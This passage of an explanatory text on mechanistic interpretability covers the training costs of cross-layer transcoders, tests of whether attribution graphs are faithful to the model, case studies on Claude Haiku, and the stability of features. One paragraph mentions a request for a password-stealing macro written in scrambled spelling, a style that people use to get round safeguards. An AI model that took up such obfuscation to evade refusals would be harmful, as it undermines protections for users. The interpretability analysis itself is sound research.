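Making a graph is cheap compared with training the CLT behind it. With L layers, a CLT needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, because each layer writes to itself and to all later ones. If the stream has d dimensions and each layer has e times as many features, Barez and colleagues give the total number of parameters as

N = (e d² / 2)(L² + 3L)

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a stream of 2,048 dimensions. With 65,536 features per layer, 32 times the number of dimensions, the formula gives about 20 billion parameters, while the model itself has about one billion. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features per layer would need about 4 billion.

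In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT of exactly this size with an open-source library they wrote for the purpose. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. Storage was also an obstacle, because training a CLT requires activations from every layer for every token. Compression reduced these from about 20 terabytes to around 4. The library passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer, which computes the graphs.

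For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues estimate the following:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | about 3,844 |

These figures are projections that assume the processors run at half their theoretical speed, although Barez and colleagues cite the larger one as the compute used in an actual training run. Anthropic's biggest CLT for Haiku used about 16 billion tokens, and the company has not said how many processor-hours it took.

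Per-layer transcoders are easier to train than cross-layer transcoders, and Lindsey and colleagues found them worse on GPT-2, but not dramatically so. *ADAG* avoids training transcoders by using the model's own MLP neurons as the nodes of the graph, and it treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a constant on the given prompt. However, using neurons brings back polysemantic units.

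## Does the traced graph show what the model itself computed?

Two programs can both return 95 for 36 + 59 even if one adds digit by digit and the other looks up the answer in a table. Since their outputs on this problem are the same, a programmer would have to change something inside each program and observe the effect to tell which method it uses.

A replacement model can predict the same tokens as the language model without going through the same intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for cases where the steps match too. They point out that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could reproduce every MLP output in its training data perfectly and still have learned a different function, which would become apparent only on unfamiliar text. They hope to reduce this risk by training on varied text and by making the CLT reproduce the MLP output of every layer,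 not just the final prediction. Neither measure guarantees faithfulness, so they test for it afterwards.

### How much of the output the features explain

The 50% match in next-token predictions for the 18-layer model and its largest CLT depends on the choice of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took passages from a public collection of text and kept only those on which the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, because very easy tokens are a poor test of a CLT's quality. The match would probably be closer on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

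The test is also demanding because the replacement model has no error terms to correct it, and because its features were trained on the original model's activations but receive the slightly wrong ones that the replacement produces. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's largest CLT and 21.7% for Haiku's, so the Haiku case studies rest on the less accurate CLT.

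In the local replacement model, error terms fill these gaps, and one can ask how much of a graph depends on them. Completeness, the score that appeared earlier in connection with pruning, measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from somewhere other than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter. It is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. The rest begins at error nodes. For one example prompt, with 10 million features in each case, the scores were:

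| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs are about equally complete, but their replacement scores differ widely, probably in large part because of path length. If every node gets a fifth of its input from errors, a path of two steps keeps 0.8² = 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 0.8⁴ = 41%. On another example prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A CLT therefore scores higher by shortening paths, whether or not the model's own computation takes so few steps.

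Errors can also dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and random capitals, for an office macro that steals passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see features related to refusal at the end of the prompt but could not trace what had activated them. The CLT had seen little text of this kind in training, and people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write this way.

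### Changing the activations

To compare mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the original model and to the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. They then measured how the activations shifted at each later layer. If the two models work the same way, the shifts should be the same.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the replacement model's shift and the original model's was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement model seems to get the size of the shift roughly right at first but the direction somewhat wrong.

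The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction gets worse gradually, but the size becomes badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation is the cause, because the original model rescales its stream after a change and the local replacement model keeps the old denominators. Larger dictionaries reproduced the original's outputs better but did not match its mechanism more closely. They did worse on size and showed signs of doing slightly worse on direction.

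Another experiment tested the graphs themselves. On 20 prompts, the researchers switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activation of every later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

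This is good evidence that the graphs identify features that matter, but some of the agreement comes from the method, because the researchers used constrained patching over the feature's own layer and the next two, where direct effects have to agree with the graph. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether the graph gets the size of the effects right. From the two experiments, Ameisen and colleagues conclude that they can predict effects a few layers away reasonably well and effects many layers away much less well.

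The researchers often had to set a group of features to a negative multiple of their original values before the output changed meaningfully, which raises a further doubt about the graph. If the features carried out a whole step of the computation, setting them to zero should remove that step. The researchers suspect that the features play the role shown in the graph but capture only part of the mechanism.

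A more convincing test is to predict a specific new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's companion paper on Haiku. Haiku completes the prompt with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The researchers then traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features in the corresponding position. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

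A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to do this, although the graph also contains a shortcut of that kind alongside the two-step path. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they ran the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because constrained patching cannot force these changes to agree with the graph.

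### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the answer, 95. At each number, some features respond to the last digit, some to the exact number and some to its rough size. The graph then divides into parallel paths.

On one path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that combination of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On a second path, features for "about 30" and "about 59" activate lookup features for approximate values. A third path works at an intermediate precision. The second and third paths together activate a feature for sums of about 92. The model then combines "about 92" with "ends in 5" to activate a feature for sums ending in 95 and produce the answer, without carrying a digit, the method children learn at school.

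The researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, while the paths for rough size stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98 with high confidence. This looks like confirmation of the graph, because the 9 in the tens place is correct and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the one remaining digit twice.

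By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should produce 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The doubled-digit explanation therefore failed its first new prediction, and Ameisen and colleagues themselves advise skepticism about such numerology.

The evidence was stronger for the claim that the paths are separate. In both experiments, the tens digit stayed the same and only the last digit changed. In the converse test, suppressing the features for rough size weakened the low-precision path and the features for the size of the sum, but did not affect the last-digit path. If a single process produced both digits, each intervention would probably disturb both.

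Two other groups have studied addition in language models using different methods. Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", many of which correspond to features in Haiku's graph. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied the vectors that represent numbers and found periodic components, which track a number's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100, as well as a component for its size. In their account, the model calculates with each component separately and combines the results at the end.

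Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high- and low-precision versions of that method, but the two descriptions don't fully match. Some important features in Haiku's graph, such as one for numbers that start with 9, can't be described in terms of remainders. Some of the less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, might be artefacts of how the CLT divides up a periodic representation. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may not divide up the computation in the most economical way. There is therefore better evidence that the model works in parallel, keeping size and last digit apart, than that it uses the exact set of components shown in the diagram.

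### Tracing a circuit that was already known

If researchers have already worked out a circuit by other means, they can trace the same behaviour and compare the results. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, using the "greater-than" task in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that certain MLP neurons work together on this task, suppressing years before the starting year and promoting years after it.

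Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, whose replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. The team built a graph for the prompt with the starting year 1711 and identified the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. They then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years and calculated which answers each feature would directly promote.

Many of the features do favour larger numbers, and the broad pattern resembles that of the neurons. The details are quite different:

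| What the feature promotes | Starting years for which it does so |
|---|---|
| Years above 12, and most strongly those above 60 | Nearly all, with little variation |
| Years from 10 to about 30 | 06 to 14 only |
| Years around 11 | 11 only |
| Even numbers | Odd years |
| Small numbers, contrary to the task | Years below 27 |

The top-row feature had the most influence on the answer 18. It promotes 62 even when the starting year is 90, so by itself it doesn't compare anything. The features that apply only to a few starting years look more like entries in a lookup table than a general rule. One feature promotes multiples of 5. The feature for even numbers is also active in ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and has no clear counterpart among the known neurons.

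These differences do not necessarily mean the graph is wrong. Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many, and combining more prompts might have removed some of the features that seem irrelevant. The calculation also includes only each feature's direct effect on the answer, not its effects through later features. For several features, the calculated effects did not fit the passages on which the feature was most active. Goodfire did not patch the features in GPT-2 itself. Doing so would have helped determine whether the model relies on narrow rules that the neuron study missed or whether the CLT has split a general rule into narrow pieces.

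### What a graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they chose their case studies from these successes, and they call them existence proofs of particular mechanisms. The estimate is informal and describes how often the researchers learned something, not how often a graph was correct. A graph might be uninformative for several known reasons.

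One limitation is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Haiku uses an induction circuit to continue the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph only connects "Sally" in the first sentence to "Sally" in the output, and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method might be seen as a step backwards in this respect, because earlier methods could explain the match.

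The problem is more serious in a multiple-choice example. Researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, Haiku answered B because of a feature that is active on text following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers later found three features that seem to be active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. They think the features probably help direct attention to the right option, but this part of the explanation involves a good deal of conjecture.

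A remedy is available in principle, because an attention score can be broken down just as an edge can. Leaving out the scaling, the score between positions i and j is

score = (W_Q h_i)ᵀ(W_K h_j) = h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j

If h_i is a sum of features with activations α_a and directions φ_a, and h_j is a sum of features with activations β_b and directions φ_b, this becomes

score = Σ_a Σ_b α_a β_b (φ_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K φ_b)

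Each term, called a QK attribution, belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. For the Sally prompt, we would expect a large term for the pair "this token is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and "the previous token was Aunt" at "Sally".

The difficulty is the number of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. Several heads may also perform one function together, so looking at each head separately could be misleading. Ameisen and colleagues left this to future work. Neuronpedia's newer graphs list feature pairs, but so far only for one small model. The objection therefore still applies to the standard graphs used in most published case studies, including all those described above, but it need not apply to circuit tracing in general.

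Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because something has switched it off. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing about this suppression, but the graph doesn't show it because the suppressed features are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and including features that were active on either. This works if researchers already suspect what is missing, so it gives up some of the method's main advantage, which is that they can start without a hypothesis.

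The CLT's shortcuts may also hide part of the model's computation. The CLT collapsed the long Copenhagen path into layer 1, but in the graph from per-layer transcoders, that path involves more than repetition. Some Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph shows none of this, so if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

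Per-layer transcoders are not necessarily more faithful overall. In the perturbation tests, both types had broadly similar cosine similarities. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the change, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. They are also more vulnerable to missing features, because if a per-layer dictionary lacks a feature for one step of a long chain, the researcher can't trace the path any further back. A sensible precaution is to trace important prompts with both types and to be wary of claims about the number or order of steps that only one type supports.

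### When several explanations pass the same test

Even if a graph passes every available test, other graphs might pass them too. An exact definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm helps explain why. Many researchers use causal abstraction, which requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

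The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the activations that supposedly encode a variable with those from a run on another input, and records the output. The researcher then makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs match. This is patching with a stricter standard of success, because the algorithm has to predict the network's exact output.

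A simple example is the XOR function, which takes two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

- Algorithm A computes P = (a or b) and Q = (a and b), and returns 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0.
- Algorithm B computes P = (a and not b) and Q = (b and not a), and returns 1 if either is 1.

They agree on all four inputs. Now run each on (1, 0), but take the value of Q from a run on (1, 1):

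| | P and Q on (1, 0) | Q on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) before the swap | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithm B | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The swap separates two algorithms that their outputs cannot. One might therefore hope that enough interchange interventions would leave only one explanation standing.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used the statistical concept of identifiability to ask whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation of a network's behavior. They studied networks small enough to check every possibility, training an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR.

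They first looked for circuits by testing whether each subnetwork could still compute XOR with everything outside it removed. Eighty-five did so perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, and found about 536 on average. That makes 45,543 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with one another.

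They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could encode the intermediate values. They tested these mappings by interchange accuracy and found 159 with a perfect score, including at least one for each algorithm. Interchange interventions can distinguish two algorithms if researchers have already decided which neurons encode which variable, but when that choice is open, each algorithm can pass the test with its own choice of neurons.

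The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. Méloux and colleagues note that their networks and tasks are toys. They also found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, presumably because the network has less spare capacity, and a language model has to do a great many things at once. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The researchers argue that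 anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why it would.

They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If an explanation is meant to predict or control what a model does, two incompatible explanations that both succeed are equally good. This is a fair reply for many engineering purposes, but it is less satisfactory for a graph whose boxes are labeled "Texas" or "about 92", because readers will take these labels as claims about what happened inside the model.

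Circuit tracing avoids one source of this multiplicity because it computes edges with a fixed calculation instead of searching for any subnetwork that works. A given transcoder and prompt therefore produce only one graph before pruning. But a transcoder with different features would give a different graph, as the comparison of cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on the Copenhagen prompt showed.

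How features relate to activations also matters. Causal abstraction uses an alignment map to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. Most researchers use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can perfectly align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

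One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently powerful map can then compute the algorithm's variables itself, whether or not the network does. Another assumption is that every output can be reached from some activation vector, so after a swap the map can select a vector that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The test therefore shows what the map can do and provides very little information about the network.

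Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. They used a standard task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Using non-linear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the task's algorithm with trained models too small to solve the task. As training went on, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The complexity of the map needed therefore gives some information about the network, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

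The proof does not apply to linear maps, which favors circuit tracing. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream along one fixed direction and writes along others, which limits its capacity to add a computation that the model lacks. However, this protection depends on the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stores some information in a non-linear form, as several studies suggest, a method restricted to directions may miss that information or break it into pieces. Removing the restriction may let researchers find whatever computation they look for, even one the model lacks.

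Researchers can respond by stating exactly what each experiment supports. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which applies the theory of causal inference to interpretability, distinguishes three levels of evidence: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other on average, and that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Switching off a circuit provides evidence of the second kind. It supports the claim that this intervention changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested, but "not yet a unique localisation" of the behaviour.

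On this view, the evidence supports a group of explanations that no experiment so far can tell apart, though new kinds of experiment can make the group smaller. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. In the addition case, an account based on lookup features and one based on remainders both imply that the last digit and the rough size of a sum can change independently, so suppressing "ends in 6" cannot distinguish them. A better test would target something on which they differ, such as Haiku's feature for numbers that start with 9.

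## Where does circuit tracing assume that features are stable?

Haiku's feature for numbers that start with 9 can help settle a dispute about addition only if it means the same thing in the traced graph as in the texts used to name it. Most published circuits depend on some assumption of this kind, but different steps of the method need different versions of it, and some steps don't need it.

### Four kinds of stability

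Dictionary stability is about whether another training run, or a dictionary of another size, would yield the same features. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, states the ideal case for two runs, A and B, roughly as

φ_i^A ≈ c_i φ_π(i)^B

Here φ_i^A is the direction of feature i in run A, π pairs each feature with its counterpart in run B, and c_i is a scaling factor. The pairing is necessary because the numbering is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run might be feature 40,000 in the other. Differences in scale don't matter, since smaller activations can make up for a longer direction, but any other mismatch is a real difference between the runs. Song argues that researchers should check for this agreement before they study how features affect one another, because otherwise the parts of a circuit may result from the random starting point of one training run.

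Context stability means that a single feature in a single dictionary represents the same thing in a recipe as in a court ruling, and at the end of a long conversation as at the beginning. Circuit stability means that the same connected features perform the same task on different prompts. Stability across layers means that a feature persists and keeps the same role in later layers. A feature that represents Copenhagen in layer 5 may no longer exist in layer 15, and if it does, later parts of the model may use it for something else.

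One kind of stability does not guarantee another. Even if every training run produced the same dictionary, a feature in it could have two meanings. A feature could also have the same meaning in every context while the model uses it in a different circuit on every prompt.

### The arithmetic and the names

A researcher can calculate the edges of a single graph correctly without knowing what the features mean. Each edge requires only the source's activation, the vectors it writes, the frozen attention weights and the vector the target reads, all of which come from the dictionary and the prompt. Explaining the graph in words also requires the features' names, which researchers chose by looking at other texts.

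Suppose a feature has an activation of about 11 in knitting patterns and about 3 in tenancy agreements. A researcher sees only knitting in the passages with the highest activations and labels the feature "knitting". They then trace the prompt "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each", which the model continues with "month". At "each", the feature has an activation of 3. Its weight to a later feature, which promotes units such as "month" and "row", is 0.4, so the edge is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Other sources add 0.8, and the total of 2.0 exceeds the later feature's threshold of 1.

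In the diagram, an arrow runs from "knitting" to "say a unit" and from there to "month". A reader would wrongly conclude that the model reached "month" by way of knitting. The edge from "knitting" to "say a unit" is correct, and patching would confirm it. Switching off the "knitting" feature lowers the input to "say a unit" to 0.8, below the threshold, and makes "month" less likely. The numbers would be the same if the label were "tenancy agreements" or "feature 4112", so the experiment supports the edge without showing that the label is right.

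The right name for the feature is also unclear. The feature might have two unrelated meanings, or one that the researcher missed, such as recurrence at fixed intervals, which applies to both rent payments and the rows of a pattern. Checking whether the feature activates on a bus timetable and on a tenancy clause about pets would help to tell these apart, but neither text is likely to be among the top examples.

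*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind that applies here. The vehicle of a representation is the internal signal that carries the information, and its content is the condition outside the system that the signal represents. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. The edges of an attribution graph connect vehicles, while the labels describe their content.

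When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", their supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan". They include such features if the features share something relevant to the prompt. This is a sensible way to describe the feature's role in one graph, but it reverses the usual order of naming, because the label comes partly from the prompt it is supposed to explain. The label is therefore not independent evidence of what the model did on that prompt.

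### Which step needs which kind

Calculating edges, pruning the graph and switching off a feature on the same prompt all work without any of the four kinds of stability. The other steps do not:

| Step | What has to stay the same | Kind of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Building every graph from one trained dictionary | The features that another run would find | Dictionary |
| Naming a feature from its top examples and using the name on a new prompt | The feature's meaning in both texts | Context |
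| Drawing a feature's writes to many layers as one node | The feature's role at each of those layers | Across layers |
| Averaging a connection over many texts | The meaning of both features in all of them | Context |
| Adding a feature's direction on another prompt | The effect of that direction | Context and circuit |
| Taking one prompt's graph as the model's method for a task | The features and their connections | Circuit |

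Ameisen and colleagues take some precautions when naming features. They draw their example passages from several public collections of text and conversations, and they include passages with middling and low activations as well as the highest. In the knitting example, these precautions might have turned up the tenancy agreements. Ameisen and colleagues still say their interpretations are typically much too coarse to account for a feature's exact activations.

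The problem with layers arises because nothing in the loss of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) makes a feature's decoder vectors for different layers point in similar directions. Suppose a "Copenhagen" feature writes (2, 0) to layer 3 and (0, 2) to layer 9, and a target in layer 12 reads the direction (0.5, 0.5). Each write contributes 1, so the graph shows a single edge of 2. But the two vectors are perpendicular, so other features could read one and not the other. The first might promote "Denmark" while the second suppresses "Sweden", and the graph would show both effects under one node with one name. Ameisen and colleagues found that some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most are in between.

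Averages over many texts can also mix different uses of a feature. One of the global weights that Ameisen and colleagues calculate is

average contribution = V(s→t) · E[1(z_t > 0) z_s]

where 1(z_t > 0) equals 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. Return to the "knitting" feature, with its weight of 0.4, and suppose that of every 100 tokens at which the target is active, 20 are in knitting patterns and 80 in tenancy agreements. The contribution is 4.4 in the patterns and 1.2 in the agreements. The average over these tokens is 1.84, which is not the contribution in either kind of text.

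Ameisen and colleagues prefer the adjusted weight described earlier, which counts a token more heavily if the target is strongly active there. Their reason is that small activations are often polysemantic. They therefore already accept that a feature's meaning can depend on how active it is. In the example, if other sources add 0.8 everywhere, the adjusted weight is about 2.5. That is higher than the plain average because the knitting tokens count for more, but it still doesn't match the contribution in either kind of text.

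Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change the model's output in a chosen way. It works only if the direction has the same effect in the new context. The Dallas experiment relied on this. Haiku's answer, "Sacramento", is good evidence that the "California" features from the Oakland prompt kept their role on a prompt that differs by one word, but weaker evidence about less similar texts. Ameisen and colleagues also report that, when they add a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often have to use activations well above its typical level. In those cases, the feature was named from one range of activations and tested in a higher one.

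They say the field's long-term goal is to find units and connections that have the same interpretation everywhere, but that their own work offers only "a locally valid attribution graph".

### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of this would be safe to assume under the strong feature hypothesis, the idea that a model's computation is made of a fixed list of features, each with its own direction and meaning. The hypothesis combines two claims. The first is the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which activations are sums of feature directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might compute entirely with directions that match no human concept. If both are true, a large enough dictionary of features completely describes the model, and one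 could look for dangerous behaviour by reading through it.

Few researchers would defend the hypothesis in this form, but a method can depend on it implicitly. For example, people who judge a dictionary by how easily they can label each feature on its own assume that the right features can be labeled that way.

Critics have argued that there is no fixed list of features to find. Suppose a model stores colour and shape separately, with three of each. Six features are enough to describe this, but a larger dictionary can learn nine, one for each combination. A red circle then needs one active feature rather than two, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If this process continued far enough, the dictionary would have one feature for every passage in the training data and would explain nothing.

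Something like this happens in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature, which should be active on all of them. They found none, and the features seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. They allow that each feature may represent a distinct kind of context that calls for "during". In that case every feature has a proper meaning, but the set of meanings depends on the size of the dictionary.

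A related objection is that a feature's meaning depends on how the rest of the model uses it. A computer program may count how many times it has repeated a step. This counter is essential, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and nobody could work out its purpose from inputs on which it was high. A language model may have similar internal variables, and top examples would be a poor guide to them.

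The deepest objection is that a model may be able to do something without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit. A chess program that searches through thousands of positions may prefer one move because the positions that follow it turned out better on average. It stores the result of the search, but it may not store a reason for the move anywhere. Explaining abilities by features also risks an infinite regress. If a model recognises Arabic by activating an "Arabic" feature, one still has to explain what makes that feature activate on Arabic, and the answer cannot always be another feature. Circuit tracing partly answers this objection, because a graph shows what activated the "Arabic" feature. But the graph can only show causes that are themselves features or tokens, and it puts the rest into error nodes.

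Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that separate directions are an efficient way to store properties when a model has to combine the same few in many ways and make decisions about each. Experiments have found many such directions. This supports the existence of some linear features, which the critics accept, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of representation. Defenders can also widen the definition of a feature to include, for instance, representations that need more than one dimension. The hypothesis then survives, but it becomes harder to say what finding would count against it.

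If the list of features is fixed, good enough dictionaries should converge on it. In 2024, critics knew of no sign of this even in toy models. Song describes later theoretical work in which dictionaries converge, up to renumbering and rescaling, if their size and sparsity match the process that generated the data. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for a language model's activations.

On a weaker view, features are useful approximations. Physicists describe some semiconductors in terms of "holes", which move like positively charged particles. A hole is only the absence of an electron, but the description predicts currents well. Williams and colleagues defend a similar position about neural networks. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, just as biologists study cells, organs and whole animals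 without asking which level is the true one. Ameisen and colleagues seem close to this view when they say that the level of abstraction they care about often differs from the level of their features.

The two views differ on what the Dallas graph could prove. On the strong hypothesis, "Texas" is an item on the model's own list. If another equally detailed dictionary produced a path without it, at least one of the dictionaries would be wrong. If the list were complete, the lack of an active deception feature would also show that the model is not deceiving anyone. On the weaker view, the graph shows that a group of features carries information that Haiku uses to choose among state capitals, as the swap with California confirmed. Another dictionary could give a different account that works equally well. The absence of a feature would prove little, because the model might do the same thing tacitly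 or in a way that the dictionary did not capture. The "during" result and the need for hand-made supernodes fit the weaker view better.

### Do features last from layer to layer?

The residual stream gives some reason to expect features to persist across layers, because what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. To check, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each layer and look for matching features in neighbouring layers. The results depend heavily on what counts as a match.

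*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) used a strict standard, matching two features across layers only if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites other work from 2024 that concluded that most features in the residual stream remain relatively unchanged.

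Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared decoder directions and required a cosine similarity of only 0.3. That is about three times the average for random pairs, but it still allows an angle of 73 degrees. These are the shares of features that had no match in the next layer:

| Transition | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
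| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | under 5% |

The break after layer 0 is clear in both models. Cho and colleagues link it to this layer encoding which token is present, before attention has brought in much from other positions. The figures for later layers are less certain. The researchers also compared the 50 main dimensions of neighbouring dictionaries, scoring 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. From layer 5 onwards, the average was 0.92 for GPT-2 but only 0.51 for Gemma, even though nearly all of Gemma's features had a match.

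In the best cases, a feature's meaning seems to persist along with its direction. For the most persistent pairs in GPT-2, the automated descriptions had a similarity of 0.68, against 0.16 for the comparison group. But a feature's role can still change with depth. When Cho and colleagues deleted features that respond to a single word, deletions in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly. A label that gives only the word would be the same in both cases.

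*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) measured how strongly features from one layer activated at others and found a less regular pattern. Features from layers 0 and 2 were strongly active at first, faded in the middle of the model and partly returned near the output. They may not have kept their meaning, because a direction that represents the word just read could represent the next word near the output.

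Crosscoders avoid matching altogether by learning one dictionary for several layers at once. A crosscoder reads the stream h_ℓ at every chosen layer, computes one set of activations, and rebuilds each layer from it:

z = S(ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_in^ℓ h_ℓ + b))

ĥ_ℓ = W_out^ℓ z + b_ℓ

S keeps only the strongest activations. Barez and colleagues point out that such a feature can persist through the layers or change along the way, and that a circuit can then skip the steps where nothing changes.

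Researchers had taken long decoder vectors at many layers as a sign that a crosscoder feature spans those layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this on four models with up to about two billion parameters, using eight places in the middle layers of each. They compared two scores, both of which run from 1, for a feature tied to one layer, to 8, for a feature spread evenly over all of them:

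norm coherence = Σ_ℓ N_ℓ / max_ℓ N_ℓ

functional coherence = Σ_ℓ S_ℓ / max_ℓ S_ℓ

N_ℓ is the length of the feature's decoder vector at layer ℓ, and S_ℓ is the average relative change in its activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of that layer. Even with eight equally long decoder vectors, functional coherence is only 1.5 / 0.8, or about 1.9, if removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%.

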